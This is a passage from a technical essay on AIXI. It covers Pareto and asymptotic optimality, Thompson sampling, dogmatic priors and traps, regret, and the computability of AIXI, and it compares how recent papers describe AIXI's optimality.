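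Despite these examples, the measure can still be used to compare agents on one agreed machine. However, Legg and Hutter wanted a general definition of intelligence. The same agent can be among the most or the least intelligent depending on the machine, so the definition is incomplete until someone justifies a choice of machine.

### Pareto optimality

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not depend on the weights, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI, because Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it.

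The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then another policy does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history h that both can reach. Some environment first produces the percepts in h, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. Both policies earn the same reward before this choice, but only π earns any after it. So the other policy does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

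The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only the history h and a single action. The environment also has finitely many states, so the same proof applies to classes of environments much smaller than AIXI's. A policy that always does nothing is Pareto optimal because some environments reward doing nothing.

### Adding exploration

We can also judge an agent by how well it does eventually. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment in the class. In the weak version, only the average of the gap over time has to tend to zero. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not achieve this in all computable environments. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) achieves the weak version for every reference machine by adding exploration to the Bayesian policy.

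Leike and Hutter list strong asymptotic optimality as impossible for the class of all computable environments, but they define policies as deterministic. Leike later proved that in stochastic environments, the expected gap between the optimal value and the value achieved by Thompson sampling, a randomised method, converges to zero. This is a weaker result than strong asymptotic optimality.

Instead of planning with the whole mixture, a Thompson sampler draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights, acts for a while as if that environment were certain, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about 100 draws in 101 give ν, in which following π is optimal. The agent needs about 101 draws on average to get a different environment, and more to depart from π if following π is optimal there too. It eventually does depart from π. If it then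 receives a positive reward, that refutes ν, and the agent can start to learn what the other actions are worth.

But if ν is the true environment, the same draw sends the agent to hell permanently. Thompson sampling cannot distinguish the two cases in advance. BayesExp has the same difficulty. Leike and Hutter point out that it must sometimes take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

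Asymptotic optimality then guarantees little, as an example with two doors shows. In one environment the left door leads to heaven and the right door to hell, and in another they are reversed. Once the agent has gone through a door, nothing it does affects its reward, so every policy is optimal from then on. An agent in hell is therefore as asymptotically optimal as one in heaven. Meulemans and colleagues make the same point about agents that explore until they have incapacitated themselves.

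Regret measures such mistakes as the difference between the total reward that the best policy would have earned and the total that the agent earned. If an agent chooses the left door with probability q, its expected regret after 1,000 steps is 1,000(1 − q) in the first environment and 1,000q in the second. At least one of these is 500 or more, and it grows in proportion to time. Leike proves that Thompson sampling makes regret grow more slowly than time in environments that let the agent recover from its mistakes. This guarantee is substantial, but it requires assuming that the world contains no doors of this kind.

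### A guided start

A teacher could choose the agent's actions before the agent takes over. A teacher who already knows which actions are safe can try some that the agent would avoid because of its prior. With the dogmatic prior for "do nothing", a single action followed by a reward refutes ν.

During guidance, the agent's estimate of the value of the teacher's policy also approaches the true value, because the convergence result holds for any policy. When the agent takes over, it will depart from the teacher's policy only if it expects to do better. That expectation may be wrong, because the lesson provides no guarantee about actions the teacher never took, and one of them may be a trap that the agent's prior makes attractive.

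The worst case over machines also remains. An environment could copy ξ throughout the lesson, whatever anyone does, and start punishing departures from π only afterward. If the prior gives this environment nearly all its weight, nothing in the lesson will weaken the agent's dogma. Even if someone fixes the machine before planning the lesson, the agent may still have a dogma about something the teacher never tried.

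*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests a related remedy for practical systems, which is to train an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources. Experience would then replace some of the arbitrary prior. This would help most with actions whose results appear in the data, and the choice of sources would become part of the prior.

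### How far AIXI is from computable

M's predictions are limit-computable, but AIXI is not. Leike proves that no program's provisional choices settle on AIXI's action after every history.

Ties help show why choosing is harder than predicting. Suppose a program's estimates of the values of two actions both converge to 0.4. Which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, and the program can't determine whether the values are exactly equal or differ by a small amount that will soon become clear. If the program keeps its current choice until another action is ahead by some fixed margin, it must eventually stop switching, though the action it ends with may be slightly worse than the best. Leike shows that such ε-optimal versions of AIXI, whose value is within ε of the maximum, are limit-computable for any ε above zero. He also constructs a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically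 optimal, a guarantee that AIXI itself lacks.

AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments, but AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable. So if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment may not be among the first agent's hypotheses. The convergence result then no longer applies, even to the agent's own policy. Leike and others have used a reflective oracle to construct wider classes that include agents reasoning about the same class. The oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs that can themselves consult it, and sometimes answers at random to avoid paradox. In Leike's version, the class is limit-computable.

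Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts, as parts of one universe. They prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some prior makes exactly that policy the agent's best response, so the problem of dogmatic priors remains in this wider class.

They also argue that predicting one's own actions may make the problem worse. Suppose an agent considers only two kinds of universe. In the first, which has 99% of the weight, it follows π and earns 0.2 per step. In the second, it departs from π and earns nothing, as it would there whatever it did. If the agent evaluates an action by conditioning on having taken it, departing from π makes the second universe certain, so departing appears worthless even though it causes no loss. The agent then keeps to π and never obtains the evidence that would correct its belief.

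### Two recent accounts of AIXI's optimality

Hutter co-wrote *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, *From AGI to ASI* and the paper on bad priors, but the three works describe AIXI's optimality differently.

Meulemans and colleagues call AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent and say it is Pareto optimal and self-optimising. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI always comes to act optimally, but they say this is false because a bad prior can prevent it. They describe the dogmatic prior and note that a suitable choice of reference machine can produce it.

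The warning is accurate, but the two properties they credit to AIXI mean little. Every policy is Pareto optimal. A policy is self-optimising if its performance approaches the best possible in every environment in the class. Hutter's theorem about Bayesian agents applies only to classes in which some policy achieves this, and Leike and Hutter state that no policy does so in AIXI's class. The example of the two doors supports their view, since no policy can approach the best possible reward in both environments.

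Genewein and colleagues make the narrower claim that AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but not the highest reward in each one. This is true for every reference machine, including one whose prior makes AIXI do nothing, because under that prior no other agent has a higher expected reward.

They also write that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploration and reward "automatically, or rather, implicitly", and that it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain. In the lever example, the agent with p = 0.05 makes the trade-off correctly according to its own prior, but it never explores. Whether that is a solution depends on whether 0.05 was a reasonable starting probability.

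Genewein and colleagues report that people often consider the choice of reference machine irrelevant in the limit, by the reasoning behind the invariance theorem, but they allow that it may matter in practice. Their overview of the theory does not mention dogmatic priors. The invariance theorem covers description lengths and predictions but not actions. A seven-bit program is enough to connect a machine on which AIXI never acts to an ordinary one, and giving the agent more time does not change its inaction. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only as a theory relative to the choice of machine.
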